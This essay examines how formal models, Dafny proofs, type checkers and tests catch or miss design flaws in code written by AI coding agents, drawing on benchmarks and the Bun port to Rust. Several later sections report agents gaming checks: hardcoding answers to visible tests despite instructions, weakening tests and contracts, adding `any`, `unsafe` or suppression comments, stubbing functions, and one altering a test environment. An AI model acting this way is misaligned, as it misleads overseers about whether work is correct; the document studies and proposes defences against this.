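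Until recently, language models were poor at writing formal models. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on writing TLA+ models of eleven existing systems. Claude Sonnet 4 got full marks for a spinlock, a lock that a thread keeps trying to take until it succeeds. Etcd's version of Raft, a method that lets several servers keep identical logs, was much harder. With the same basic set-up, three of the language models failed the syntax check, and only 7.7% of the code's actions matched Claude Sonnet 4's TLA+ model.

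*Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) reports that leading models later averaged nearly 100% on syntax, about 46% on matching the code and 41% on invariants. The models tend to describe the textbook protocol instead of the program they are given.

Specula scored 100% on all of these measures with Claude Opus 4.8, while the same model without Specula's tools and feedback loops scored 81% overall. However, the test covered only five systems, which the researchers selected themselves, and several of the researchers had also designed the benchmark. The bugs are better evidence. The researchers had reported 89 of the 249 to developers, who had confirmed 68. One was a deadlock that had been in GCC's library for parallel programs for at least five years.

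A typical system took under four hours and cost $57, whereas experts had needed months to write such models by hand. On the five systems, Specula found 62 bugs with Opus 4.8, 10 with Sonnet 4.6 and none with Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.8 without Specula found only two, but those runs cost far less, so they don't show what it could have found with an equal budget.

Agents also have to work out which rules a system is meant to follow. Textbook Raft requires most servers to save an entry to disk before it counts as committed. The MongoDB database can be set to count an entry as committed once most servers hold it in memory, which is faster but riskier. A check against the textbook rule would report this deliberate choice as a bug. Specula found the correct rule in the history of changes to MongoDB's code.

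Specula works from finished code, so it finds design mistakes late. If agents can now write useful models this cheaply, a team could have one written before coding starts. Neither SysMoBench nor Specula tests whether agents build better systems when the model is written first.

### Proving a module against other modules' contracts

A proof about code avoids the gap between model and code, because the tool checks the program itself. Dafny is a programming language with contracts and a verifier built in. Verus provides something similar for Rust. Both pass much of the proving to an automatic solver. In Lean, which is dependently typed, programmers write more of the proof themselves.

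Here is the shop's refund code in Dafny, along with a caller from another module:

```dafny
class PaymentRecord {
  var paid: int
  var refunded: int

  method Refund(amount: int)
    requires 0 < amount <= paid - refunded
    modifies this
    ensures refunded == old(refunded) + amount
    ensures paid == old(paid)
  {
    refunded := refunded + amount;
  }
}

method RefundOrder(record: PaymentRecord)
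  requires record.paid == 100 && record.refunded == 0
  modifies record
{
  record.Refund(60);
  record.Refund(60);   // error: precondition could not be proved
}
```

Dafny checks the two methods separately. For `Refund`, it assumes the precondition and proves that the body satisfies the postconditions. For `RefundOrder`, it uses only the contract of `Refund`, not its body. After the first call, the contract guarantees that `refunded` is 60 and `paid` is still 100. The precondition of the second call requires 60 to be at most 100 − 60, so Dafny rejects the call. An Eiffel contract would report the same mistake only when the program made the second refund, and a property-based test only when it generated a second refund.

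Because of this separation, the payments programmers can rewrite the body of `Refund` without affecting proofs about its callers, as long as the new body meets the contract. This is Parnas's information hiding applied to proofs. If they change the contract, for example by limiting each refund to £50, verification fails in every caller that relied on the old limit, including `RefundOrder`. These failures give the programmers a list of places to fix, much as exhaustiveness checking does, but for a rule about amounts.

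ACCU's *Local Reasoning Can Help Prove Correctness* points out that two correct components can still form an incorrect program. Dafny guards against this by checking at each call that the caller meets the called method's precondition. But the contracts have to include enough information. Suppose `RefundOrder` correctly calls `Refund` for £60 and then £40. Dafny would accept this, but if somebody deleted `ensures paid == old(paid)` from `Refund`'s contract, Dafny would report an error at the second call, even though both methods still worked correctly. `modifies this` allows `Refund` to change `paid`, and without the deleted line, nothing in the contract would rule that out.

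### Loop invariants and lemmas

Loops need extra statements because a verifier can't try every possible number of repetitions. This code adds up a list of refunds:

```dafny
var total, i := 0, 0;
while i < |amounts|
  invariant 0 <= i <= |amounts|
  invariant total == Sum(amounts[..i])
{
  total := total + amounts[i];
  i := i + 1;
}
```

A loop invariant must hold before the loop starts, and each repetition must preserve it. The second invariant here is that `total` is the sum of the first `i` amounts. When the loop ends, `i` equals the length of the list, so `total` is the sum of the whole list.

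The verifier may also need a lemma, a smaller theorem that helps prove the main one. Suppose the programmers define `Sum` as the first amount plus the sum of the rest. The loop adds amounts at the other end, so they need a lemma stating that appending an amount to a list increases its sum by that amount. The lemma has to be proved by induction, even though it is obvious to a person.

Proofs can be longer than the program they verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) had agents write Lean projects with proofs. The strongest agent's median project contained 65 lines of agent-written code and 1,077 lines of proof.

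A failed proof is also harder to interpret than a type error, because the code may be wrong, the contract may be too weak, or a lemma may be missing. Dafny's documentation warns that irrelevant facts can hinder the solver too. Small changes can then determine whether the proof succeeds, times out or fails.

Changing verified code often means repairing its proofs. *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* (Wilcox, Anton and colleagues, 2016) presented the first formal proof of Raft's safety and called reverification "inevitable". Existing code may also be unsuitable for proof. According to *Formally verified cloud scale authorization*, Amazon's engineers had to rewrite the program that checks permissions before they could verify it.

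### Can language models write the proofs?

If models can write the invariants and lemmas, these costs matter much less. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44% |
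| Lean | GPT-5, 17.9% | 27% |

The researchers suggest that Lean's score was low because models had learned it mainly from mathematics. They also inspected a small sample of successful solutions and judged that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications poorly translated from another language. The proofs for these solutions were valid, but they didn't show that the code did what the original task required.

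Models have improved quickly at the simpler task of helping Dafny verify existing code. The best result on the DafnyBench benchmark was 68% in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89% the next year. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7%.

Most of these tasks involve a single function. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested contracts between functions in *Local Success Does Not Compose*. They joined two to five functions in a chain, removed the contracts, and asked models to write new ones that Dafny could verify. Given eight attempts at each, the best model succeeded on only 7% of the programs. The most common failure was a fragile specification, such as a postcondition slightly too weak to satisfy the next function's precondition. In a revised version of the paper, the best result on such chains was 2%. But the best model in the first version was Claude 3.5 Sonnet,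 which is now very old.

Newer models do much better on verified Rust systems. According to *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 proved 92% of all tasks and 87% of those whose original proofs used helper lemmas. The code and specifications already existed, so the model had to supply only the proofs.

Vero sets a broader task, closer to building a real program. It contains 43 multi-module Lean projects. The function signatures and specifications are fixed, and agents have 90 minutes to write the code and prove every specification. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 27 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but nine of its 16 unfinished projects still had more than ten left to prove.

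In Vero, specifications that referred to another module were hardly more likely to fail, although the introduction attributes the unsolved projects partly to invariants that span modules. The highest failure rate, 47.1%, was for specifications requiring an output to account for every relevant input, which usually need an argument about the whole computation. Nearly all the completed projects also had lemmas that several proofs shared, so planning which lemmas to build seems to matter more than whether a specification crosses a module boundary.

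The agents settled on their code in the first half of the run. When a proof got stuck, they usually kept working on it and seldom rewrote the code to make it easier to verify. Rewriting can help a lot. In five runs where agents chose simpler algorithms than the reference code, they proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the reference code. But on harder projects, rewriting code sometimes broke proofs elsewhere.

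Like the Rust experiments on early compiler errors, Vero doesn't test the choice of modules and interfaces, because somebody else had already made that choice.

### Bugs in verified systems

A proof's guarantees hold only if its assumptions do. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

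The bugs were in the specifications, the tools, and the thin layer of code that connects a verified program to the operating system. For the shop, this layer would include the web page that passes a refund to `Refund`. If unverified code calls the compiled method with £120 on a £100 payment, nothing checks the precondition, so the proof offers no protection.

A specification can also be too weak. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the study, gives the example of whether a system should carry out a request at most once. Without that requirement, the refund function could be proved correct and a repeated message could still trigger the same refund twice.

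In the worst case, a specification is so flawed that any code satisfies it. Suppose a function's precondition mistakenly requires the refund amount to be both above and below £50. No amount satisfies this, so the verifier can prove anything about the function, including that it never refunds money. Programmers call this a vacuous proof. *Static coverage in deductive software verification* describes a method that finds such contradictions in Dafny code, along with code that no specification constrains.

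Vero gives a recent example of proofs that did not cover efficiency. Agents chose simpler algorithms that were correct but less efficient than the originals. The specifications covered results but not running time, so a refund report that took an hour instead of a second could satisfy all of them. Breen and colleagues likewise found that verification success and run-time test performance measure different aspects of generated code.

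But the study of verified distributed systems is also good evidence for proofs. As Faria (2017) points out in a mailing-list reply about the study, the researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking for them. This result is impressive because, in protocols like these, rare orders of events can cause bugs that tests miss.

Proofs remove whole classes of error, so engineers can direct ordinary tests at the fewer places where errors could remain. For example, AWS used a Dafny implementation of Cedar, its language for access rules, to prove security properties. The proof doesn't cover the Rust version that customers use, so the engineers run both versions on the same inputs and look for differences.

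## When does code pass every check and still have a bad design?

Suppose the shop's program compiles, follows its dependency rules and passes its property-based tests, and Dafny has verified the refund code. The payments module could still return the first provider's receipt to 25 other files.

Code can pass every check and still be badly designed for four reasons. No algorithm can decide every interesting question about a program's behavior. Some design qualities concern changes that nobody has requested yet. A specification can be wrong or ambiguous. Code can also satisfy a check without achieving the check's purpose, for example by switching it off. The first reason is the best known, but it seldom explains a bad division into modules. Not knowing what will change is a much more common reason.

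### What no algorithm can decide

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has a given behavioral property, if some programs have that property and others don't. A property is behavioral if any two programs that always behave alike either both have it or both lack it.

The argument is short for rule 2, which requires payment before shipping. Suppose somebody wrote a function `ships_unpaid` that could determine, for any program, whether it ever ships an unpaid order. Take any program `q` that has nothing to do with the shop, and build this program around it:

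```python
def trap():
    q()                  # may run forever
    ship(unpaid_order)
```

`trap` ships an unpaid order only if `q` finishes, so `ships_unpaid` would also reveal whether `q` finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so `ships_unpaid` cannot exist.

Useful checkers escape the theorem by giving something up. Type checkers reject some good programs. Rust rejects this line, in which `paid` is a `PaidOrder` and `unpaid` is an `UnpaidOrder`:

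```rust
let order: PaidOrder = if 2 + 2 == 4 { paid } else { unpaid };
```

The program would always choose the paid order, but the type checker doesn't work out which branch will run, so it requires both to have the right type.

Linters and tests accept some bad programs. Liu and colleagues, who translated C programs into Rust, note that no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent. They therefore compared the programs' outputs on test inputs, which can miss a difference. Dafny requires the programmer to write annotations, such as contracts and loop invariants. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but Dafny still rejects a correct program if it can't complete the proof.

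A single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, far too many for a checker to search, although in principle it could try every state because computers have finite memory.

These compromises are usually tolerable. If the type checker rejects a harmless line, an agent can write it differently. Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to rule 6, that adding a second payment provider should require changes only to the payments module. Whether a program follows this rule depends on its source code, not its behavior, as with Parnas's two indexing programs. A checker can analyze the source code, but it would need a list of the future changes to check for.

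### Testing a design with a trial change

Programmers can approximate rule 6 with a dependency rule that lets only the payments module import the provider's library. They could also forbid public functions in payments from returning the provider's types, which would catch the exposed receipt. But an agent could copy every field of the receipt into a new type called `ShopReceipt`. The code would then pass both checks, even though other modules would still depend on the provider's fields.

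A more direct test is to have an agent add an invented second provider to a copy of the program, run the tests, and list the files it edited. If the agent had to edit files outside payments, rule 6 is probably false. The programmers can then delete the copy. Few teams would have paid people to make changes they planned to discard, but agents make such trials much cheaper.

Whether the design passes the trial depends on the invented provider. If that provider approves cards immediately, as the first one does, the agent may need to edit only the payments module, and the design could pass. A real second provider might handle bank transfers and take two days to confirm each one. The same design could then fail, because the orders module might need a new waiting state and the emails to customers might need to explain the delay.

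A design that makes one change easy can make another harder. If the shop represents its providers as a sum type, adding a provider means editing every function that matches on it. If each provider is instead a separate object with the same set of functions, adding a provider takes one new file, but adding an operation such as partial refunds means editing every provider. Programmers call this the expression problem. Some techniques make both changes easy, but they complicate the code, and that effort is wasted if neither change is ever needed. A team can test how well the design handles likely changes, but it can't anticipate every future request.

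### How agents' code changes as requests arrive

SlopCodeBench tests agents on requests they couldn't see when they chose their design. Its specifications describe only a program's external behavior, so the agents choose the modules and internal interfaces themselves. Orlanski and colleagues measure code quality separately from correctness.

Their measure of structural erosion uses cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of places where a function can branch. Each function's mass is:

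`mass = complexity × √(lines of code)`

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 2 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones have a combined mass of 80, so erosion is 160/240, or 0.67.

That is close to the average of 0.68 for the agents' programs. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python repositories, which averaged 0.34. Their second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other code. It averaged 0.44 for agents and 0.19 for the repositories. Erosion increased in 77% of agent runs and 53% of the repositories' histories.

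In one run, the main function of the program Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The program accepted seven options, each of which a user could write in two ways, and the function had a separate pair of nearly identical branches for each one. A short helper function could have replaced these branches.

Ordinary linting would have missed most of this growth. Duplicated code increased by 96% over the stages, but the number of matches per line with the 137 patterns, which a linter could check for, rose by only 0.3%.

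The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the agents wrote new programs in a few large steps, while the repositories included mature projects. Most of the agents' programs also failed at least one hidden test, so the benchmark mainly describes code that doesn't pass every check. The benchmark also doesn't measure how much erosion slowed the agents down. The average cost per stage more than doubled between the first stage and the last, but the later requests may simply have been harder. The researchers could separate the effect of erosion from that of harder requests by giving agents the same late request with a well-designed program to start from.

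Erosion is also an imperfect measure of design. An agent could split a function with a complexity of 16 into two arbitrary halves, which would reduce erosion to zero in the example above without making the program any easier to change.

Better instructions improved the code but didn't stop it from getting worse. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that listed bad patterns to avoid and another that required a written plan first:

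| Model | Erosion, basic prompt | Erosion, list of bad patterns | Erosion, written plan | Stages passed, basic prompt | Stages passed, list of bad patterns | Stages passed, written plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

Both prompts reduced erosion substantially, mainly because the programs started with better code. Quality then usually declined at about the same rate as without the prompts. The exception was GPT 5.4 with the list of bad patterns, whose code improved over the stages. The prompts also tended to lower the share of stages passed, though the figures for the basic prompt come from each model's best run, which may exaggerate the drop.

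Evidence from real projects is mixed. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) follows agents' code after projects accept it and estimates that its risk of needing a later correction is 1.49 times that of human code (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.12). But *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) finds that developers undo Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. Both papers measure mistakes that somebody noticed, so neither shows how hard the code was to extend.

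### When the written rules are not the intended ones

Even a correct check is only as good as the rule it checks. For example, Luu, the programmer who also ran the Zstandard and Pandoc tests, asked agents to implement the board game Guards of Atlantis 2. Its rules are much less precise than the Zstandard specification, and the agents scored about zero in every language.

One card lets a player attack a neighboring unit and adds that the player "may repeat once on a different enemy hero". Heroes and minions are both units. Read literally, "different" implies that the first target was also a hero, so a player who attacked a minion couldn't repeat the attack. The intended rule allows it, as a note on the card explains. Other cards use the same wording without the note, and players are supposed to know that the exception still applies.

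The game's designer tells players to follow the rules exactly as written, which is correct for many cards. So an agent couldn't solve the problem by always reading the rules literally or always using common sense. Luu also supplied a correct list of frequently asked questions, comments from players' discussions and a set of opening moves. A person could work out the intended rules from this material, but the agents didn't.

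A stricter language wouldn't have helped. An agent that reads the card literally can write a precondition that the first target must be a hero, and Dafny can then prove that the program always enforces that rule, even though the rule is wrong.

Luu had built the reference version of the game by guiding older models through repeated consistency checks, which took a month or two. After a while, the models stopped making progress. When a model found two rules that seemed to conflict, it changed one and then adjusted other code to match. Sometimes it changed a correct test into a wrong one. A correct program would then fail the test, and the error message would mislead the next agent.

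Another person had implemented the game separately with a model's help, and comparing the two versions revealed about ten bugs in each. Such a comparison works well when the versions contain different mistakes, but it can't reveal that both implementers misunderstood a rule in the same way.

The experiment used only one game, but Luu reports that models could implement two others, Scout and Azul, from their rules on the first attempt. Luu also argues that they could easily handle a much more complex game if its rules were clearly written. The ambiguity therefore seems to explain much of the failure.

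Even careful specifications can have gaps. The official description of Zstandard is unclear about whether one unusual kind of input is legal. Only about 10% of agents passed a test of this case on their first attempt, and the released Zstandard program failed it too. Luu removed the test.

The shop's rule 4 has a similar gap. It limits a customer's total refunds to the amount they paid, but perhaps the shop also wants to send £10 to a customer whose parcel arrived late. If that counts as a refund, a customer who has already been fully refunded can't receive it. A contract would enforce the rule as written, but the programmers would still have to ask the shop's owner what the rule was meant to prevent.

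### Switching off the checker

An escape hatch is a language feature that switches a check off locally. In TypeScript, for example, an agent can remove a type error by giving a value the type `any`. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 type-related pull requests (proposed sets of changes) by agents with 269 by people. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 for people. They also used more type assertions, such as the cast to `PaidOrder` shown earlier.

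The ninefold difference probably overstates how much more readily agents use `any`. Lee and colleagues counted uses per pull request, not per line, so larger changes would raise the count. Agents also used about twice as many different advanced type features, including harmless ones, which suggests that their changes involved more work with types. The agents also differed from one another, with Copilot removing more uses of `any` than it added and Cursor adding about 2.5 for every one it removed.

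The harm from `any` is also uncertain. Bogner and Merkel found that avoiding it in human-written projects had some benefits but was not significantly associated with fewer bugs. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (2025) describes Python code in which developers used the equivalent type, `Any`, even though a precise type existed.

Rust's best-known escape hatch is `unsafe`. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, is an example of its heavy use. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner says he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the translation from Zig, another language, and discloses that Anthropic, which makes the model, owns Bun. Before the first release, Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), itself written by AI, counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks and judged that programmers could remove about 9,300 of them.

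According to devtake, a technology site, the translation had 681,000 lines of Rust. That is about 20 `unsafe` blocks per thousand lines. The site compares this with uv, a Rust program for installing Python packages, which has 73 blocks in roughly 350,000 lines, or 0.2 per thousand. But the two programs do very different jobs. Bun constantly calls a JavaScript engine written in C++, which requires `unsafe`, and Sumner chose to keep the original architecture. Even without the 9,300 removable blocks, Bun would have nearly 30 times as many per line as uv. So the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from using a model.

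Liu and colleagues describe how models often wrap code in `unsafe` to make the error disappear when the borrow checker rejects a translation. In their experiment, which gave models repair instructions for each kind of error, only 1.19% of the files contained `unsafe`. Models also sometimes call `Box::leak`, which never frees a value. The borrow checker accepts the program because references to the value remain valid, but memory use may keep growing. `Box::leak` is part of safe Rust, so a search for `unsafe` wouldn't find it.

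Programmers can also silence a linter with a comment on the offending line. There don't seem to be any published counts of how often agents do this compared with people, only individual cases. The personal site kenrinzero describes a project that turned on a rule against catching every kind of error at once and then silenced it with 1,066 such comments. The site doesn't establish how many of them an agent wrote.

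Suppressing a warning is sometimes correct. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that decides whether each warning is real, then fixes the real ones and suppresses the false alarms. The agent in *AgenticTyper* adds a suppression comment when it can't remove a type error without changing what the program does. If the error reflects a bug, the comment marks it for a person to review.

### Tests and contracts that check too little

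An agent can also pass a test by weakening it. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far of how agents and people change tests, covers 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. However, changes made with an agent's help were more likely to add tests, and less likely to modify or delete them, than human changes of similar size in the same project. The odds of a deletion were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high, depending on the kind of change.

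Merged pull requests may not show the worst behavior, because reviewers could have rejected changes that removed important tests. The researchers also didn't judge whether each modification weakened a test. When agents helped modify tests, though, they were more likely to add assertions, which compare the actual result with the expected one.

New tests can check very little. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, searched 86,156 changes that agents had made to test files and found weak or no explicit checks of the result in 80.2% of them. A change to a test's setup may not need such a check, so this doesn't mean 80.2% of the tests were useless. Milanese and colleagues, however, found that tests added with an agent's help were more likely than tests written by people to include some way of judging the result. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) reports that agents' assertions were only somewhat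 weaker than people's.

For cross-module rules, mocks are a more serious concern. A mock is a stand-in for a real module that returns whatever the test's author has chosen. For example, a test of the shipping module could use a mock of payments that returns "paid". The test would pass even if the real payments module returned "paid" when the card company had only approved the charge. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. Mocks are useful for testing a module quickly and alone, but they can hide the kind of misunderstanding that breaks rule 2.

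Contracts can be too weak as well. Suppose an agent can't get Dafny to verify the shop's refund code, and replaces its contract with this one:

```dafny
method Refund(amount: int)
  modifies this
  ensures refunded >= old(refunded)
{
}
```

The postcondition requires only that the refunded total doesn't go down. The empty body satisfies it, so Dafny verifies a refund function that never refunds anything. Callers that relied on the old contract may now fail to verify, which would reveal the change, but if no verified code calls `Refund`, nothing will reveal it.

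### Making checks harder to avoid

The simplest remedy is to ban the escape hatch in the build. A Rust programmer can put `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of a package, and the compiler will then reject `unsafe` everywhere in that package. Linters can reject `any` in TypeScript. If one part of the program needs the feature, the programmers can put that part in a small, separate package and review it carefully. An agent may respond to a ban by using another escape hatch, such as a cast or `Box::leak`, so the programmers should check how the agent removed an error as well as whether the error is gone.

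A total ban on suppression comments would often be too strict. The linter thai-lint, which is aimed at AI-written code, reports suppressions and skipped tests that lack a recorded justification. An agent can write a plausible justification, so a person still needs to approve it. The tool's documentation includes no measurements of how well this works.

Another remedy is to keep the rules where the agent can't edit them, as with the shrinking list of old violations. The build can take the linter settings, contracts and tests from a protected copy, and the agent can propose changes for a person to approve. The protection should cover the test environment too, because in the faulty Git benchmark described earlier, one agent's change there affected the scores of later runs. AgenticTyper similarly protects a program's behavior. After each edit that adds types, it compiles the code to JavaScript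 and compares the result with the original, so it can warn the agent about any change to the running program.

The programmers can also hold some tests back, as Luu did in the Pandoc experiment. Some agents recognized a visible test's input and printed the expected answer, even when Luu had told them not to cheat. Others wrote code that handled variations of the visible tests but little else. Several agents passed every visible test with programs that were useless for anything else.

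When Luu told the agents that hidden tests existed, none passed all the visible tests on the first attempt at the highest effort setting, but they scored substantially better on the hidden tests. Luu observed this while setting up the experiment and doesn't give the exact scores. Still, it suggests that hidden tests can improve an agent's code as well as measure it.

Hidden tests lose their value if the programmers show the agent each failure, because it can then write a special case for that input. Luu sometimes tells an agent only that its program has a bug, and finds that the agent sometimes makes a more general repair than if it knew which test had failed. The agent then has to find the mistake without the precise information that a compiler error or a shrunk test case would give it.

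## Can an agent with immediate error messages do without planning?

A reactive agent doesn't work out the later consequences of its steps, so something else has to stop it from building on a bad design. Error messages could do this if four premises were true:

1. Every serious design mistake produces an immediate error that points to its location.
2. Whenever a check fails, some small repair makes progress without undoing earlier repairs.
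3. The checks exist before the code.
4. Code that passes every check has a good enough design.

Suppose *n* checks fail and each repair reduces that number by at least one. Every check then passes after at most *n* repairs, and the design is good enough, so the agent never has to look further ahead than the current errors.

Premises 1 and 4 are false as general claims, because some designs fail only when someone requests a change the checks don't cover. But a team could still have the checks enforce rules 1 to 5 and leave rule 6 to a person. Whether the agent could then do without planning depends on whether small repairs are enough and where the checks come from.

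The evidence so far suggests that agents can do a lot of work by fixing one error at a time once somebody has chosen the design, but there is little evidence that they can choose a good design that way.

### Three correct repairs and a worse boundary

Suppose the shop's payments module tells other modules only whether a payment succeeded, so none of them depends on the provider. Three requests then arrive, each with a test that fails at first. A reactive agent makes the smallest repair that passes each test:

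| Request | Smallest repair | Failing checks afterwards | Files outside payments that rely on the provider's details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell customers why the bank declined their card | Return the provider's decline code and look it up in the email code | 0 | 1 |
| Cancel orders paid for with stolen cards | In orders, compare the code with 43, which this provider uses for stolen cards | 0 | 2 |
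| Delay parcels when the provider suspects fraud | Return the provider's fraud score too and read it in shipping | 0 | 3 |

Each repair works, and none undoes an earlier one. But a second provider would have different codes and scores, so each repair makes the module boundary worse even though every check passes.

In a better design, the payments module would translate the provider's codes and scores into its own types. If the agent switches to this design now, the number of files with errors rises from zero to three, because the three outside files won't compile until the agent updates them. An agent that accepted only changes that reduced the number of errors would never start. To start, it has to expect a benefit that doesn't appear in any current error message, which takes at least a little planning. The plan can be very short, though, because once the agent makes the switch, the compiler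 lists the files that need editing.

### Continuing from a bad first version

The programmer who ran the Zstandard and Pandoc tests also compared, on one task, a single run at the ultra setting with a medium run followed by repeated instructions to keep working. On average, the ultra run did better for the same cost, and its lead was larger for the same amount of time.

The comparison favored the repeated runs because they ended as soon as the program passed all the hidden tests, while the ultra run got no signal that it could stop. The programmer's explanation is that an agent can become anchored to a bad solution and stop making progress.

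Some developers try to prevent this by clearing the agent's conversation before each repetition. In this comparison, that did worse than keeping the conversation. Clearing it may remove a misleading idea, but the bad code is still there. The programmer has often found it better to throw away code and have a model rewrite it than to have the model modify it.

This was only one task, and the tests were hidden, so the agents didn't get a precise error for every mistake. Such errors might have helped some of the medium runs recover. The ultra setting also makes the agent do more work of every kind, so its advantage may not come from planning.

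### Repairs that break earlier work

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated repairs over a longer stretch of a project's history. Each of its 100 tasks starts with an old version of a Python project. The goal is to pass the tests of a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits newer.

Agents have up to 20 rounds to pass the tests. In each round, one agent, the Architect, studies the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements. A second agent, the Programmer, edits the code to meet them. The benchmark then runs the tests and feeds the results into the next round.

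A regression is a change that makes a previously passing test fail. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided them in more than half. The models made most of their progress in the first four rounds. Weaker models tended to use all 20 rounds without finishing, so more rounds of feedback didn't make up for their weakness.

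The benchmark's score can give more weight to early or late progress. Let *a(i)* be the share of the gap in passing tests that the agents have closed after round *i*. (It is negative if they have broken more tests than they have fixed.) The score over all rounds is:

`score = sum of (γ^i × a(i)) / sum of γ^i`

Suppose one model's progress over three rounds is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and another's is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With γ = 1, both score 0.4. With γ = 2, which makes later rounds count more, the first scores 0.49 and the second 0.31. When Chen and colleagues increased γ, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the rankings, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. So quick early progress did not reliably predict how well a model would do later.

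On the tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models usually wrote code that scored better than the human developers' code on Pylint, a linter that checks things like naming and line length. All 20 usually scored worse on the maintainability index, a formula that takes complexity into account. This fits the shop example, in which code can be tidy line by line and still get harder to change. But the index is crude, and Orlanski and colleagues consider it useful only as a broad summary.

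SWE-CI is good evidence that repairs often undo earlier work, but it doesn't test an agent with immediate errors and no plan. Neither agent could run the tests, so a regression stayed hidden until the end of the round. Every round also began with the Architect's analysis, which is a kind of planning. The results date from March 2026, and each company's newer models scored higher than its older ones, so current models would probably do better.

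### Does writing the checks count as planning?

Immediate errors arguably move planning into the checks rather than remove it. Somebody has to decide that paid and unpaid orders need different types before a compiler can reject an unpaid order, and which module owns the database before a dependency check can protect it. An agent that writes the checks before the code is planning. If it writes them afterwards, they are likely to describe whatever design the code already has.

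The first of three replies to this is that programmers can reuse checks. The borrow checker's rules apply to every Rust program, so nobody planning the shop has to think of them. Sumner gives this as a reason for moving Bun from Zig to Rust. His team could have written its own ownership types in Zig and enforced them with a style guide, but he considered compiler errors better feedback.

The second reply is that the agent doesn't have to write the checks. In the Rust experiments on early compiler errors, for example, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues supplied the function signatures. Somebody else then has to do the planning for the agent.

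The third reply is that a team can add checks as problems appear, as the OpenAI team did with Codex. This takes less foresight, but somebody still has to notice the first instance of each mistake.

Immediate error messages work best for rules that many programs share, such as never using memory after freeing it. They work less well for decisions specific to one program, such as whether a shop's payments module should hide decline codes, because no existing tool contains such a rule.

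### Porting Bun in 11 days

Sumner's port of Bun from Zig to Rust shows how much agents can do when the design and the checks already exist. The Zig program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Its test suite, which makes over a million checks, is in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without being translated. One engineer supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time, and after 11 days the Rust version passed every test on all six platforms. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. The model use cost about $165,000 at list prices.

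Much of the work was reactive. At one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A script grouped them by package and file, and the copies of Claude divided them up. For each batch, one copy fixed the errors, two reviewed the fixes, and another applied the corrections. The copies then worked through the failing tests in a similar way. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

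But a good deal of planning came before this. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a porting guide. Agents then studied every field of every data structure to determine how long its data had to stay in memory, and recorded this in a table for other agents to follow. Sumner tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

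The module boundaries needed a plan too. The Zig program compiled as a single unit, but Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster. Rust doesn't allow circular dependencies between packages, and the code had them. His first attempt to remove them, before the port began, wasn't enough. He then had agents decide and write down where each piece of the code involved should go before they moved any of it. Fixing the circular dependencies revealed the 16,000 errors. As with the shop's decline codes, improving the structure initially increased the number of errors. Sumner doesn't report trying to remove the circular dependencies one error at a time, so we can't conclude from his account that this would have failed.

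When Sumner asked for every package to compile, the agents replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but don't do the function's job. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

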